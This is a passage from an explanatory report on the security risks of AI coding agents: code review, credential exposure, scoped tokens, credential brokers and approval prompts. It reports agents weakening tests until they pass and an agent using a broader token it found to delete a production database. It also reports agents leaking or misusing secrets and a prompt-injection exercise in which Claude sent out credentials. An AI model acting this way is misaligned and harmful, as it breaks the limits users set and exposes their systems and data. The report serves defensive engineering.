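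A protected branch can also have required checks, which are tests that must pass before a merge. These catch many ordinary faults automatically, but an agent that can edit the tests can weaken them until they pass. Reviewers should be suspicious of a pull request that fixes a failing test by changing the test.

Code owners are people who must approve changes to particular files. The bookshop could let any colleague approve a change to the order form, but require the database administrator to approve migrations and the operations team to approve changes to workflow files. The few experts can then focus on reviewing the files that can do the most harm.

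Two pull requests can each pass their tests and still break the branch once both are merged. Suppose one agent renames a function while another adds a call to it under the old name. Each change works alone, but the program fails when both are on main. A merge queue prevents this by testing each pull request against the latest version of main plus the changes ahead of it in the queue. Such conflicts will happen more often as a team runs more agents in parallel.

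Administrators can often bypass these rules and can always change them. An agent running with an administrator's credential may be able to do the same, so people who start agents shouldn't use administrator accounts for everyday work.

### Separate working copies for parallel agents

Agents can also interfere with each other before anything reaches the server. If two agents edit the same folder, one may commit the other's half-finished changes, or switch branches while the other is running tests. Git worktrees avoid this by giving each agent its own folder and branch, while all the folders share one stored history.

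In June 2026, Claude Code blocked background sessions from editing the shared folder until they moved into a worktree. By August, according to Anthropic (2026), this isolation also covered shell commands that reached back into the shared folder, which an agent could otherwise use to make the same edits.

Worktrees separate files but little else. They share history, so an agent in one worktree can delete or move a branch that belongs to another. Two worktrees on one laptop may also use the same development database, so one agent's migration can break the other's tests. An agent that runs migrations needs its own database as well as its own folder.

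Cleaning up worktrees is another risk. Until May 2026, if git couldn't remove a worktree, Claude Code deleted the folder outright, which could destroy unfinished work and files that git wasn't tracking. A Claude Code agent that finishes coding in a background worktree now commits its work, pushes it and opens a draft pull request without asking. This protects the work from a bad clean-up but adds to the pull requests that somebody has to review.

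### Does review become a formality?

Agents can produce pull requests faster than people can read them. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites a count of more than 400,000 pull requests opened by OpenAI's Codex on GitHub in the two months after its release. Anthropic says that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25 per cent more pull requests, though keen adopters might have increased their output anyway. Critics of mandatory review argue that under this load reviewers click approve as a formality, which protects nothing.

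Merge rates don't show how carefully reviewers check agents' work. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) notes earlier reports that people merge agents' pull requests less often than each other's. Its analysis of 40,214 pull requests from 2025's main public dataset found that attributes of the submitter mattered most for both groups. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a study in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicate work, and failed builds or tests, so rejections include pull requests that nobody read.

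Duma and colleagues, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), found no human review record for 61.4 per cent of agents' pull requests. Many GitHub projects have only one active developer, which could explain part of this figure. But *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same repositories, and people's were far more likely to get a purely human review. Comments on agents' pull requests were also more often instructions to the agent, which don't necessarily assess its code.

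Reviewers also seem to grow less critical of agents' work with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. Between their earliest and latest reviews, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. Approval rates for human work in the same repositories fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The paper interprets this as habituation under a growing workload, but reviewers may instead have learned which tasks to give an agent and therefore had less to correct. The median pull request stayed the same size, but this does not rule out the second explanation because size is a poor measure of quality.

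An approval may not mean what a team assumes it means. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a fintech startup that required every pull request to have an approval from an account other than the author's. Agent sessions submitted all 88 approvals that the team lead's account gave to the engineers' pull requests. Agents were also involved in the 259 approvals from the engineers' own accounts. One engineer left the line-by-line reading to agents and automated tests. They also approved two pull requests on condition that someone fix a misleading figure, but the server doesn't support conditional approvals, so it counted both as approved.

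Even there, the rule may have had some effect. Reviewers requested changes on 5.2 per cent of pull requests after the rule applied to everyone, up from 2.7 per cent. The typical wait from opening to merging rose from 1 hour to nearly 22, although the company changed other things at the same time.

Other studies show people putting more effort into reviewing agents' code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took 11.8 per cent more rounds of review than human code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than people's, though all five agents' pull requests merged faster on average. A quick merge could mean a careless review or an easy task. The evidence is probably mixed because these averages combine hobby projects with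 professional teams, and trivial fixes with risky ones.

The best evidence that lighter human review can be safe comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), which describes a company that told its developers to double their output. The company kept up mainly by moving review to automated tools and, later, by approving some pull requests automatically. Pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times their earlier level, but those that undid an earlier change rose only to 1.4 times, so their share of all pull requests fell by about a fifth. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

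This is reassuring about ordinary bugs at one company, but it is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. A single migration that deletes customers' records would barely change those averages, and reverting the pull request would not bring the records back.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that an agent's approval is enough for most commits, including bug fixes and refactors (changes to the structure of code that shouldn't alter what it does), and that people should review only high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code. The studies give this some support, since people who approve dozens of pull requests a day are unlikely to read them all closely. But high-risk changes can be hard to recognise. The one-word Terraform rename that would destroy the bookshop's database looks like a harmless refactor, so an agent could approve it under this policy. If the team sorts pull requests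 by the files they touch rather than by the agent's description, a code-owner rule for the Terraform files would send the rename to someone who knows to read the plan.

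## What risks does an agent's access to credentials create?

A developer can't undo the leak of a password the way she can restore a deleted file or revert a bad commit. Suppose the bookshop's agent deletes a settings file that contains the key to the payment service. The shop can restore the file from a backup. If the agent instead copies the file to a public website, the shop has to assume that someone now has its key, even though nothing is missing and no program fails.

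### Misuse, disclosure and lasting exposure

An agent misuses a credential when it uses the credential for a purpose the issuer didn't intend, as the PocketOS agent did with a token meant for managing web domains. In *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, a user on Google's developer forum describes another case, in which Google's coding agent acted without being asked. It read the project's .env file, which commonly holds passwords and tokens, and printed the tokens for the user's Telegram bots. It then used the tokens to call Telegram's live service and tried to send messages to several chats.

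GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, points out that an attacker can misuse an agent's credentials either by stealing a key or by manipulating the agent into using the access it already has.

During ordinary work, an agent can disclose a credential, or the data it gives access to, to someone who shouldn't have it. In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, an agent tried to share a script for debugging through Gist, GitHub's service for posting snippets of text, although the user might have considered the script confidential. *PixelLeak*, a September 2026 report by the security vendor Glow, found more than 13,000 internal images on GitHub from developers at over 300 organisations. The developers had asked their agents to attach screenshots to changes for review, and the agents put the images where anyone could see them.

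A leaked credential remains a risk for as long as it works, which may be long after the agent has stopped. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, cites a median of 94 days to fix a secret leaked in a public repository, a figure from Verizon's 2025 data breach report. TurboGeek's *29 Million Secrets Leaked* repeats a GitGuardian finding that 64 per cent of the secrets first leaked in 2022 were still active in 2025. In *Security post-mortem & suggestion*, another user on Google's forum describes an agent that put an API key in app code that every visitor's browser downloads. Somebody found the key and ran up about $6,700 in charges.

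After a key leaks, its owner has to revoke it, replace it in every program that uses it, and search the service's logs for requests that nobody on the team made. Revoking the key doesn't retrieve customer records that someone has already downloaded. The logs may also not show what happened. Anthropic warns that when hidden instructions lead an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request.

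### Where an agent finds keys

An agent doesn't have to look hard for credentials on an ordinary developer's computer.

| Place | What it often contains | How an agent may come to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Passwords and tokens that programs receive when they start | It lists all the variables to find out why a program fails |
| .env files | The same kind of values, saved in the project folder | It checks the project's settings before running tests |
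| Cloud configuration | Keys to the company's cloud account, saved in the home folder | It looks for the reason a cloud command failed |
| Git history | Keys that someone committed and later removed | It searches old commits for the source of a bug |
| Command output | Tokens in error messages and debugging details | The harness returns the output to the model |
| Tool configuration | Keys for the agent's add-ons, and commands the developer has approved | It repairs or changes its own setup |

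Many of these places store credentials as plain text, which an agent can read as easily as the programs that use them. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists plain-text secrets among four weaknesses that the company's red team, which tests systems by attacking them, kept finding in AI agents over six months.

### From a file to a commit

The bookshop sends its delivery notes to a courier company, so the developer keeps the courier's API key in her .env file. When the agent's first test fails with an authentication error, the agent opens that file to find the key's name. The harness adds the file's contents to the model's context (the text the model works from) and sends that context to the model provider's servers. The key stays in the conversation, so later requests to the model may include it too.

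Many harnesses also save a session log on the laptop so that the user can resume later, and that log now contains the key too.

The agent then writes a new test and pastes the key into the code to make the test pass. The developer told git to ignore the .env file, but that rule doesn't cover a copy of the key in another file. Endor Labs, a security vendor, says models often paste keys into code because they aim for code that runs. The agent commits the test and pushes its branch, so everyone with access to the repository can read the key. Even if the agent deletes the line in its next commit, the key is still in the history.

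Knostic, another vendor, reports that Claude Code wrote its chief executive's key for Google's Gemini service into a test, then pushed the test to a branch of his project.

In a small experiment, the blogger Roleke put realistic fake secrets into six projects, asked coding agents to look around and help with the setup, and recorded everything they sent to the model provider. Every agent sent at least one secret in every project on every run. The prompt encouraged the agents to read configuration files, so other tasks might expose less. Sending a key to the provider is less serious than publishing it, because the developer already trusts that company with her code, but it creates a copy that she can't delete herself.

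### Keys in old records

Claude Code can save an approved command in a settings file so that it doesn't have to ask for approval again. If the command contains a password, the password is saved too. The security blogger who writes ironPeak approved commands after glancing at them for half a second, and later found the settings file in a repository's history, containing database passwords and API keys.

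Apiiro, a security vendor, searched public repositories for the same mistake. It found 1,122 secrets in local settings files and another 1,160 in git history, shared settings files and saved conversations, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026). Those figures add up to 2,282, but Smith's *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (2026) gives a total of 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories. The study can't show how common the mistake is without a count of the repositories that had these files but no secrets.

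Session records can leak from other companies' systems too. Foma (2026), a personal blog, summarises an incident report that Cursor published in November 2026. Cursor shared a storage area with Fireworks, a company that runs AI models. An attacker used an access key leaked on Fireworks' side to copy records of coding sessions that Cursor was allowed to use for training. A few of the records, from less than 0.01 per cent of customers, still contained credentials.

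That gave the attacker access to online business tools and then internal systems. The attacker then placed a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where at most 5,000 users could have received it over about eleven hours. Most of the session records dated from 2025, so the credentials had probably been there for months.

Cursor responded by scanning its stores for secrets. Foma argues that software should remove a secret before it saves a record, because someone could copy the secret before a later scan finds it. For example, the export function in Hermes, an open-source agent, left out obvious files such as .env and session transcripts, but included error reports containing full requests to online services, including credentials. Foma found seven such reports on one computer.

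### Twenty-four times out of 25

In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt looked like a routine request for help, but one step told the agent to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats, according to Anthropic.

Claude's defences against such attacks rely heavily on what the user wants. That helps when an agent starts searching for tokens nobody mentioned, because the search goes beyond the request. In the exercise, the user gave the instruction, so the action matched the request exactly. Nothing in the conversation revealed that the employee didn't know what instructions the prompt contained.

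A flat rule against sending credentials to unfamiliar addresses would remove the need to judge intent, but only if something outside the model enforced it. Anthropic concludes that the only defence that works in this case is to block the outgoing connection and keep the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

The exercise shows only how reliably one prompt worked once an employee had pasted it. In a real attack, the number of employees who fell for the trick would matter just as much.

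Claude resists instructions much better when they are hidden in content it reads. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1 per cent of single attempts, and in 5 to 6 per cent of cases when they adapted their attacks over 100 attempts. The benchmark and the exercise differ too much to compare directly, but the gap is what one would expect if the defences depend on distinguishing the user's instructions from everyone else's.

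After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat, to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added a unique marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### The missing configuration file

In November 2026, a coding assistant apparently leaked credentials without an attacker's involvement. According to *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), the assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected all the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords. TechRadar, which published the story, says the assistant exposed production passwords and tokens for a human-resources system after repeatedly reading entire configuration files across ten sessions.

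TechRadar tagged the story with AI Scout, a product of the security vendor NordLayer, so the research behind it may well come from a company that sells protection against such leaks. The assistant's confession in the headline is weak evidence of why it acted, for the same reason that the Replit agent's confession is.

The behaviour is plausible, since listing every environment variable is a quick way to find a missing setting and many developers do it. But the command also returns every password stored there, when the agent needs only one value. Requesting that value by name would have been just as quick and exposed far less. The harm also depends on where the output went. If it stayed in the session, it reached the model provider and the log, but if the assistant included it in its review, colleagues could read it too.

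*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious case from late 2026. A defence contractor connected a personal coding agent with administrator credentials to the Pentagon's unclassified network. Over two months, the agent sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. If this second-hand account is right, the agent had far more access than it needed and faced no restrictions on sending out what it read.

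### Counting leaked secrets

The largest count comes from GitGuardian, which scans public code on GitHub for text that looks like a credential. Its 2026 report found 28.6 million new secrets in 2025, 34 per cent more than the year before. Secrets for AI services rose by 81 per cent to 1,275,105, and 24,008 secrets were in configuration files for agents' tools. The growth alone is weak evidence about the effect of agents, because more code on GitHub would raise the total even if developers were no more careless, and GitGuardian sells a remedy.

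GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2 per cent of commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5 per cent of all public commits.

GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool for this difference. People who use Claude Code may start more new projects, connect more online services or have less experience, and any of these could cause more leaks without the agent doing anything wrong. Larger commits are also more likely to contain a secret. The 1.5 per cent isn't a purely human rate either, because agents made some of those commits.

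Radware's *The New .env* shows that it can be hard to tell whether a person or an agent leaked a credential. Radware, a security vendor, searched public repositories for credentials in instruction files, where developers tell an agent how to work on a project. It found Google API keys most often, but also passwords for production databases and keys for payment services. In two-thirds of the repositories with such a leak, the key didn't appear in any of the project's other documentation.

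Developers write many of these files themselves, perhaps thinking of them as private notes to the agent. A developer who leaks a key this way wouldn't have written it down without the agent, but a study that looked only at code written by agents would miss the leak.

### Malware that looks for developers' keys

Criminals target developers' computers because one machine may hold keys to a company's code, cloud account and databases. They often get in through a supply-chain attack, in which someone adds malicious code to a library that many projects use. The code then runs on every computer that installs the library.

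Sonar analysed Mini Shai-Hulud, malware that spread this way. It searches for more than 80 environment variables and more than 130 file locations where developers keep credentials. Sonar calls it the first such attack found in real use that was designed to persist through coding agents' sessions. Restarting the agent therefore doesn't reliably remove it.

Vyskočil and colleagues mention other supply-chain attacks in 2026, including one on the Axios library in March and one on Mistral AI's client software in May. In a third, on LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to AI models, the attackers tried to steal the keys that agents use to contact their model provider. These keys are hard to protect because the agent software normally needs them to work. Vyskočil and colleagues conclude that the key has to be hidden from the program that uses it.

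Malware of this kind can read a developer's files directly once it runs under her account, with or without an agent. An agent adds to the risk mainly because it may install libraries without asking, and because keys also collect in its logs and settings.

Attackers also look for faults in the agents' own software. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a malicious project run code as soon as a developer opened it in Claude Code, before the developer had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for that agreement before reading the project's settings. OECD's *Vulnerabilities in Cursor AI Coding Environment Expose Developers to Code Execution* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes flaws in Cursor that gave attackers access to API keys and session tokens. Some of these flaws were still unfixed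 in April 2026. Fortune (2025) reported critical flaws that left tools from Cursor, GitHub and Google open to prompt injection. These reports show that attackers had ways in, but don't include the number of developers who lost keys as a result.

Hegelich and colleagues also recount a theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in October 2026. The attackers infected one developer's computer through a fake job test. They then used an internal AI tool to reach two more engineers and obtained a token for deploying software, which eventually led them to the system that authorises payments. The theft affected about $6.34 billion. The attackers could have stolen the first developer's keys without AI, but the internal tool gave them a way to reach his colleagues.

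### Don't people leak keys too?

People also leak credentials, and did so long before coding agents existed. Hardly anyone used coding agents in 2022, so almost all the secrets that leaked that year and still worked in 2025 were leaked through human mistakes. McDaniel (2026) notes in *AI Insider Threat* that official definitions of an insider threat depend on a person's access, whatever their intentions. On that view, an agent with an employee's credentials poses much the same kind of risk as the employee.

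GitGuardian found that, in public repositories, commits made with one agent contained secrets about twice as often as commits in general. Private repositories may be different, and the figures don't cover misuse of keys or copies of keys left in session logs. A fairer test would be to give similar developers the same tasks with and without an agent, then count every copy of each key.

An agent can read every settings file in a project within seconds, and one developer may run several agents at once. If agents doubled both the number of commits a team makes and the share that contain a secret, the team would leak four times as many secrets.

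Agents also don't reliably learn from mistakes. A developer who pastes a password into a code review will probably remember it for years, but an agent starts its next session with no memory of the mistake unless someone has saved the lesson where the agent will read it. This may be why the assistant in Udinmwen's story kept reading whole configuration files.

People and agents may differ most in how they treat text from strangers. A person who reads a web page telling her to send someone her password will almost always ignore the instruction. An agent usually ignores it too, but an attacker can try many times. Hegelich and colleagues compare this to the "confused deputy", a problem that the computer scientist Norm Hardy described in 1988. A program takes its authority from two sources but can't keep them apart, so one source can get it to use the other's authority. For a coding agent, the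 two sources are the user and whoever wrote the text it is reading.

Anthropic believes that a human contractor given the same script in its February exercise would also have sent out the credentials. That is plausible if the contractor ran the script without reading it, but one who carried out the steps by hand could have asked why a setup task needed to send a key to an outside address.

The objection also seems to assume that an agent replaces a person. On a laptop, the agent usually works alongside a person and uses her keys, which she can still leak herself.

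## How can an agent use a service without holding a powerful key?

An agent has to call the courier company's service to test the bookshop's delivery notes. It doesn't need the developer's own key, and may not need to see a key at all. Developers can remove a key before the agent starts, give the agent a weaker or shorter-lived one in its own name, or keep the key outside the sandbox in a separate service that adds it to approved requests.

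### Removing secrets before the agent starts

A project often needs a key only during setup. Suppose the bookshop has a private code library that requires a token to download. In Codex's cloud environments, the developer can save that token as a secret, which OpenAI removes once the setup script has downloaded the library. The agent then has the library but not the token, so it can't misuse or disclose the token.

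This fails if the developer saves the token as an ordinary Codex environment variable, because those stay set for the whole task and the agent can read them. A setup script can also expose the token, for example by writing it into a package manager's configuration file. That copy would probably still be in the container when the agent starts. It could also outlast the task, because OpenAI keeps the prepared container for up to 12 hours. On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone who uses the environment shares that container.

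On her own computer, the developer has to keep credentials out of the agent's reach herself. Anthropic warns in its guide to deploying agents securely that even read-only access to a code folder can expose credentials. It suggests copying only the source files the agent needs, or leaving out .env files, cloud configuration and private keys.

A secrets manager stores a company's keys centrally, but that alone doesn't keep them from an agent. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out that if a program fetches a key and puts it in the agent's environment, code written by the agent can read it.

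Removing the key is the best option when the agent doesn't need it. But the delivery-note agent needs the courier's service while it works, so the developer has to find a safer way to give it access.

### Narrowing the scope

Narrowing a key's scope limits the damage that an agent can do by misusing it or a thief can do if it leaks. Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's database, offers four kinds of access, according to Abdelwahab. One is OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an app limited access to an account without sharing a password.

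| Kind of access | What it covers | Could it have deleted PocketOS's production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the account, in every workspace the user belongs to | Yes, and it did |
| Workspace token | One workspace | Yes, if production was in that workspace |
| Project token | One project, or one environment within it | Probably not, if it covered only staging |
| OAuth | Whatever the user has explicitly granted to another company's app | Only if the user had granted permission to delete volumes |

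Abdelwahab describes the three tokens as differing in where they work, but mentions no limits on what they can do there. PocketOS wanted its token to manage web domains. If those were production domains, even a token restricted to the production environment might have been able to delete the production volume.

Lee (2026), in *Sandboxing coding agents*, describes giving each agent a GitHub token that expires and works for only one repository. The agent can use it to read and change code, issues and pull requests, but can only read the results of automated tests. Lee reports that no agent has needed more access so far.

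PocketOS ended up with Railway's broadest token because it was, in Abdelwahab's words, "the path of least resistance". The same thing can happen on any service whose form doesn't show how much each token can do. A developer who chooses too narrow a scope gets an error within minutes, but one who chooses too broad a scope may not notice for years, because everything works. Trial and error therefore leads people towards the broadest token. A label such as "domains" adds to the confusion, because it describes the token's intended use without limiting what the token can do.

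Documentation can also lead people to give agents broad access. Lee uses Docker Sandboxes, whose documentation recommends a command that stores a single GitHub credential shared by every sandbox. Lee advises against this because it would give every agent access to the whole GitHub account. Adding an option to the same command stores a separate credential for each sandbox instead.

Narrow scopes are harder to choose for agents than for ordinary programs. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions aren't fully predictable. A team can start with a narrow token and widen its scope when the agent reports that it is stuck. But when the agent at PocketOS lacked access, it looked for another token, so this approach works only if the agent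 can't find a more powerful one.

### Shortening the life

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an article from August 2026, warns that people often give agents long-lived tokens because that is the fastest way to get a prototype working. Many of those agents exist only briefly, but their tokens keep working long afterwards.

A short-lived token mainly limits how long a leaked copy can be used. Once the token expires, copies in logs, commits and saved conversations stop working, even if nobody has noticed the leak. The attacker who copied old Cursor sessions, most from 2025, could not have used the credentials in them if those credentials had expired within a day.

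Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, call static API keys an "antipattern" for agents and want every agent's credential to have an expiry time and renew automatically. Their paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, and some of them work for AWS, OpenAI and Okta.

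Railway's remote MCP server, which gives agents a fixed set of tools for managing projects, already uses short-lived tokens. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent can reach, and no token stays on the user's disk. Abdelwahab goes too far in saying that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, because an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project.

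If the agent's program can automatically get a new token every hour, the one-hour limit restricts anyone who steals a copy but doesn't restrict the agent. An attacker who stays inside the sandbox can also steal the next token. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession helps against theft by tying each token to a separate private key, without which the token is useless.

### What a leaked key is worth

Suppose the bookshop's hosting account contains 12 projects, and a key leaks as soon as someone creates it.

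| | Account-wide key, valid for 90 days | One-project, read-only key, valid for one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Projects it opens | 12 | 1 |
| Hours it works | 2,160 | 1 |
| Project-hours of access | 25,920 | 1 |
| Can a thief delete a database? | Yes, in any project | No |
| Can a thief copy customer records? | Yes, from every project | Yes, from one project |
| Time left if the thief finds it a day later | 89 days | None |

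The owner is unlikely to catch the first leak in time. If catching it took 94 days, the median Verizon reported for secrets leaked in public repositories, the key would work for its full 90 days.

The second key isn't 25,920 times safer, because some projects matter much more than others and a thief may need only minutes. If the project it opens holds 200,000 customer records and the service returns 100 records a second, the thief can copy them all in about 33 minutes.

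Scope and lifetime also protect against different accidents. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so an account-wide token valid for one hour would have allowed just as much damage. A narrower scope could have prevented the deletion. The expiry date matters more for a key that sits unnoticed in an old log.

### Giving the agent its own identity

Suppose the bookshop's log shows that the developer's account deleted 40 orders at 3.12 p.m., when she had three agents running under her login. Nobody can tell from the log whether she or one of the agents deleted them. If she suspects an agent, she can't revoke its access without revoking her own and stopping the other two.

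If each agent had its own account, administrators could see in the log which agent was responsible and disable only that one. Neither is possible when an agent inherits its user's identity. NIST therefore recommends that agents have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, all linked to the person or system that operates them.

Kasselman and colleagues describe how a token can carry that link. One field identifies the agent and another the user it is acting for, and the service must consider both when deciding whether to allow a request. The bookshop's order system could then let the developer delete orders herself but refuse the same request from an agent acting for her.

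Anthropic's Claude Cowork has a simpler arrangement, in which the user's credentials stay on the host computer and the virtual machine gets a token with reduced scope for that session. Revoking the token doesn't affect the user's own access. Anthropic still treats the wider question of agent identity as open, and suggests that agents may end up with a blend of their own identity and their user's.

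A developer can get some of these benefits without a separate account. Lee sets the author name on an agent's commits to "Micah Lee (agent)" and signs them with a key that only agents use. GitHub accepts that key for signing but not for logging in. Lee can revoke the agent's GitHub token separately, but the token belongs to Lee's own account, so anything the agent does on GitHub other than commits appears under that account without the agent label.

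A separate identity helps people investigate and stop an agent, but it doesn't prevent the first mistake. An agent with its own administrator account can delete a database as easily as one that uses the developer's.

Standards for agent identity were still unfinished in late 2026. In February, Booth and colleagues had proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing standards could apply to agents, with software deployment pipelines as one possible use. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference session. The demonstration was still only planned at that point. NIST summarizes the responses and invites further comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which now uses SI, for superintelligence, in place of AI.

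The IETF's working group on identity for software workloads had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues by September. Adoption means the group will develop it further, and it could still change a good deal. Companies needn't wait for the final version, though, because the draft mostly combines existing standards such as OAuth.

### One request through a broker

A credential broker is a service outside the sandbox that adds the real credential to approved requests, so the agent never sees it. The broker usually takes the credential from a vault, a protected store for keys. OpenAI and Anthropic offer vaults for agents that run on their servers. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar method for sandboxes on a developer's computer.

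Suppose the delivery-note agent runs in one of OpenAI's hosted sandboxes and needs a test label from the courier. The details, except for the fifth step, come from OpenAI's late-2026 documentation.

1. The developer stores the courier's key in a vault under the name COURIER_KEY and lists the courier's server as the only host that may receive it.
2. OpenAI starts the sandbox with a placeholder in the variable COURIER_KEY. If the agent prints the variable, it sees only the placeholder.
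3. The agent's test script puts the placeholder where the key would normally go and sends the request.
4. The broker, a network proxy outside the sandbox, checks the destination. The sandbox's network settings must allow a connection to that host, and the vault must allow the key to go there.
5. Some brokers also check the operation. The bookshop's own broker could let the agent create a test label but refuse to cancel a shipment. OpenAI's vault settings accept only host names, so its users have to limit operations elsewhere.
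6. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.
7. The courier accepts the key and creates the label, and the broker passes the reply back to the agent.

The request changes in just one place:

```
Leaves the sandbox:   Authorization: Bearer PLACEHOLDER
Reaches the courier:  Authorization: Bearer (the real key)
```

This protects against disclosure. If the agent pastes the placeholder into a commit, saves it in a log or sends it to a stranger, nobody outside the sandbox can use it. Kasselman and colleagues would require this separation, because a model can't reveal a credential it never had.

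The two checks in the fourth step should stay separate. In Anthropic's vaults, a credential can be set to "unrestricted", which lets the proxy send the key to any host the sandbox can reach. Anthropic notes that the sandbox's network policy is then the only limit on where the key can go. If that policy also allowed a code-hosting site, the agent could mistakenly send a request there, and the proxy would attach the courier's key.

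### Making a broker work

The broker has to read a request before it can insert a key, but programs normally encrypt their requests. Anthropic's deployment guide describes two solutions. The first is a proxy that decrypts each request, adds the key and encrypts it again. The sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificate, and some programs ignore the usual proxy settings, as Node.js's built-in function for web requests does by default.

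The other solution is a custom tool. The agent asks the tool to fetch or push code, and a program outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request. This avoids the decryption, but someone has to provide a tool for each service.

A broker can also hold the key that the agent's own software uses to contact its model. The attack on LiteLLM targeted this kind of key. Claude Code has a setting that sends requests for the model to a proxy, which can add the key.

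Placeholders don't work for keys that sign requests, because a program needs the real key to calculate the signature. This is a significant gap because AWS normally requires signed requests. For these keys, OpenAI recommends keeping the key in the team's own application and giving the agent a function that performs only the required operation.

Vaults also differ in how they handle a changed key. With Anthropic's vaults, running sessions use the new key on their next request, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. OpenAI's existing sandboxes keep the old key, so the user has to start a new session to use the new one. Deleting a key from OpenAI's vault doesn't stop a running session or cancel the key with the company that issued it, so after a leak the developer still has to revoke it with that company.

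Some keys have to stay inside the sandbox. If a team runs an agent in its own sandbox, OpenAI requires a key there to connect the sandbox to its service. Code written by the agent can read this key, so OpenAI limits the damage by giving it permission only to connect environments.

### What a broker can't prevent

A broker keeps a key secret from the agent but doesn't make the agent's requests safe. If the key for the courier's service permits cancelling shipments and the broker checks only the host, the agent can cancel every shipment without seeing the key. Allowing requests to a host can give the agent access to every function available there, as Anthropic found with Cowork.

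A vault would have only partly protected PocketOS. The agent couldn't have found the Railway token in an unrelated file, and since it was working on staging, it should have had no access to the token. But if someone had attached the token to that session and allowed Railway's host, the broker would have added the real token to the deletion request.

The command Abdelwahab reproduces shows that the agent sent its request to a general address for Railway's API, with the instruction to delete the volume in the body. Checking the address more closely would therefore not have helped much. A broker would have had to read the body to distinguish the deletion from a harmless request to the same address.

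The service's replies can also leak keys. If a key lets its holder create new keys, the agent can ask the service for one, and an ordinary broker will pass the reply containing the new key back into the sandbox.

A team therefore has to limit which operations the agent can perform, as well as hide the key. It is usually most reliable to set this limit in the service itself, with a narrow token or a read-only database role, because it then applies whichever route a request takes. When the service offers only broad keys, the team can restrict the agent's tools instead. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent connects to GitHub with a token from a vault but gets only two tools, one for searching issues and one for reading them. The agent has no tool for closing an issue, even if the token permits it.

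For requests that pass through several programs, Kasselman and colleagues recommend transaction tokens, each valid for only one transaction with fixed details. If the bookshop used one to refund £12, nobody could reuse it to refund £1,200. The token would not stop an agent from requesting the wrong refund.

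## Do approval prompts and automatic reviewers catch dangerous actions?

An agent with narrow access can still do harm within its limits, so many coding agents show an approval prompt before a risky action. Claude Code and Codex can instead send the request to an automatic reviewer. In the available tests, people approved most dangerous commands. Automatic reviewers did much better when a command was obviously dangerous, but often failed when the danger depended on something the user hadn't mentioned.

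### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of approval prompts. In August, it put the figure at 97 per cent.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most prompts are for harmless actions, such as running the project's tests. If 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9 per cent of requests. Codex's automatic reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves about 99 per cent of the requests it receives. Claude Code's users also refuse when they have a reason to, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes, though many of them may just want a different approach.

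Developers' own accounts are better evidence of inattention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was 61 per cent among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so developers who are careful with code don't seem to be much more careful with commands.

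Even among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. The reason isn't clear from the survey, but people who approve more may also see more go wrong.

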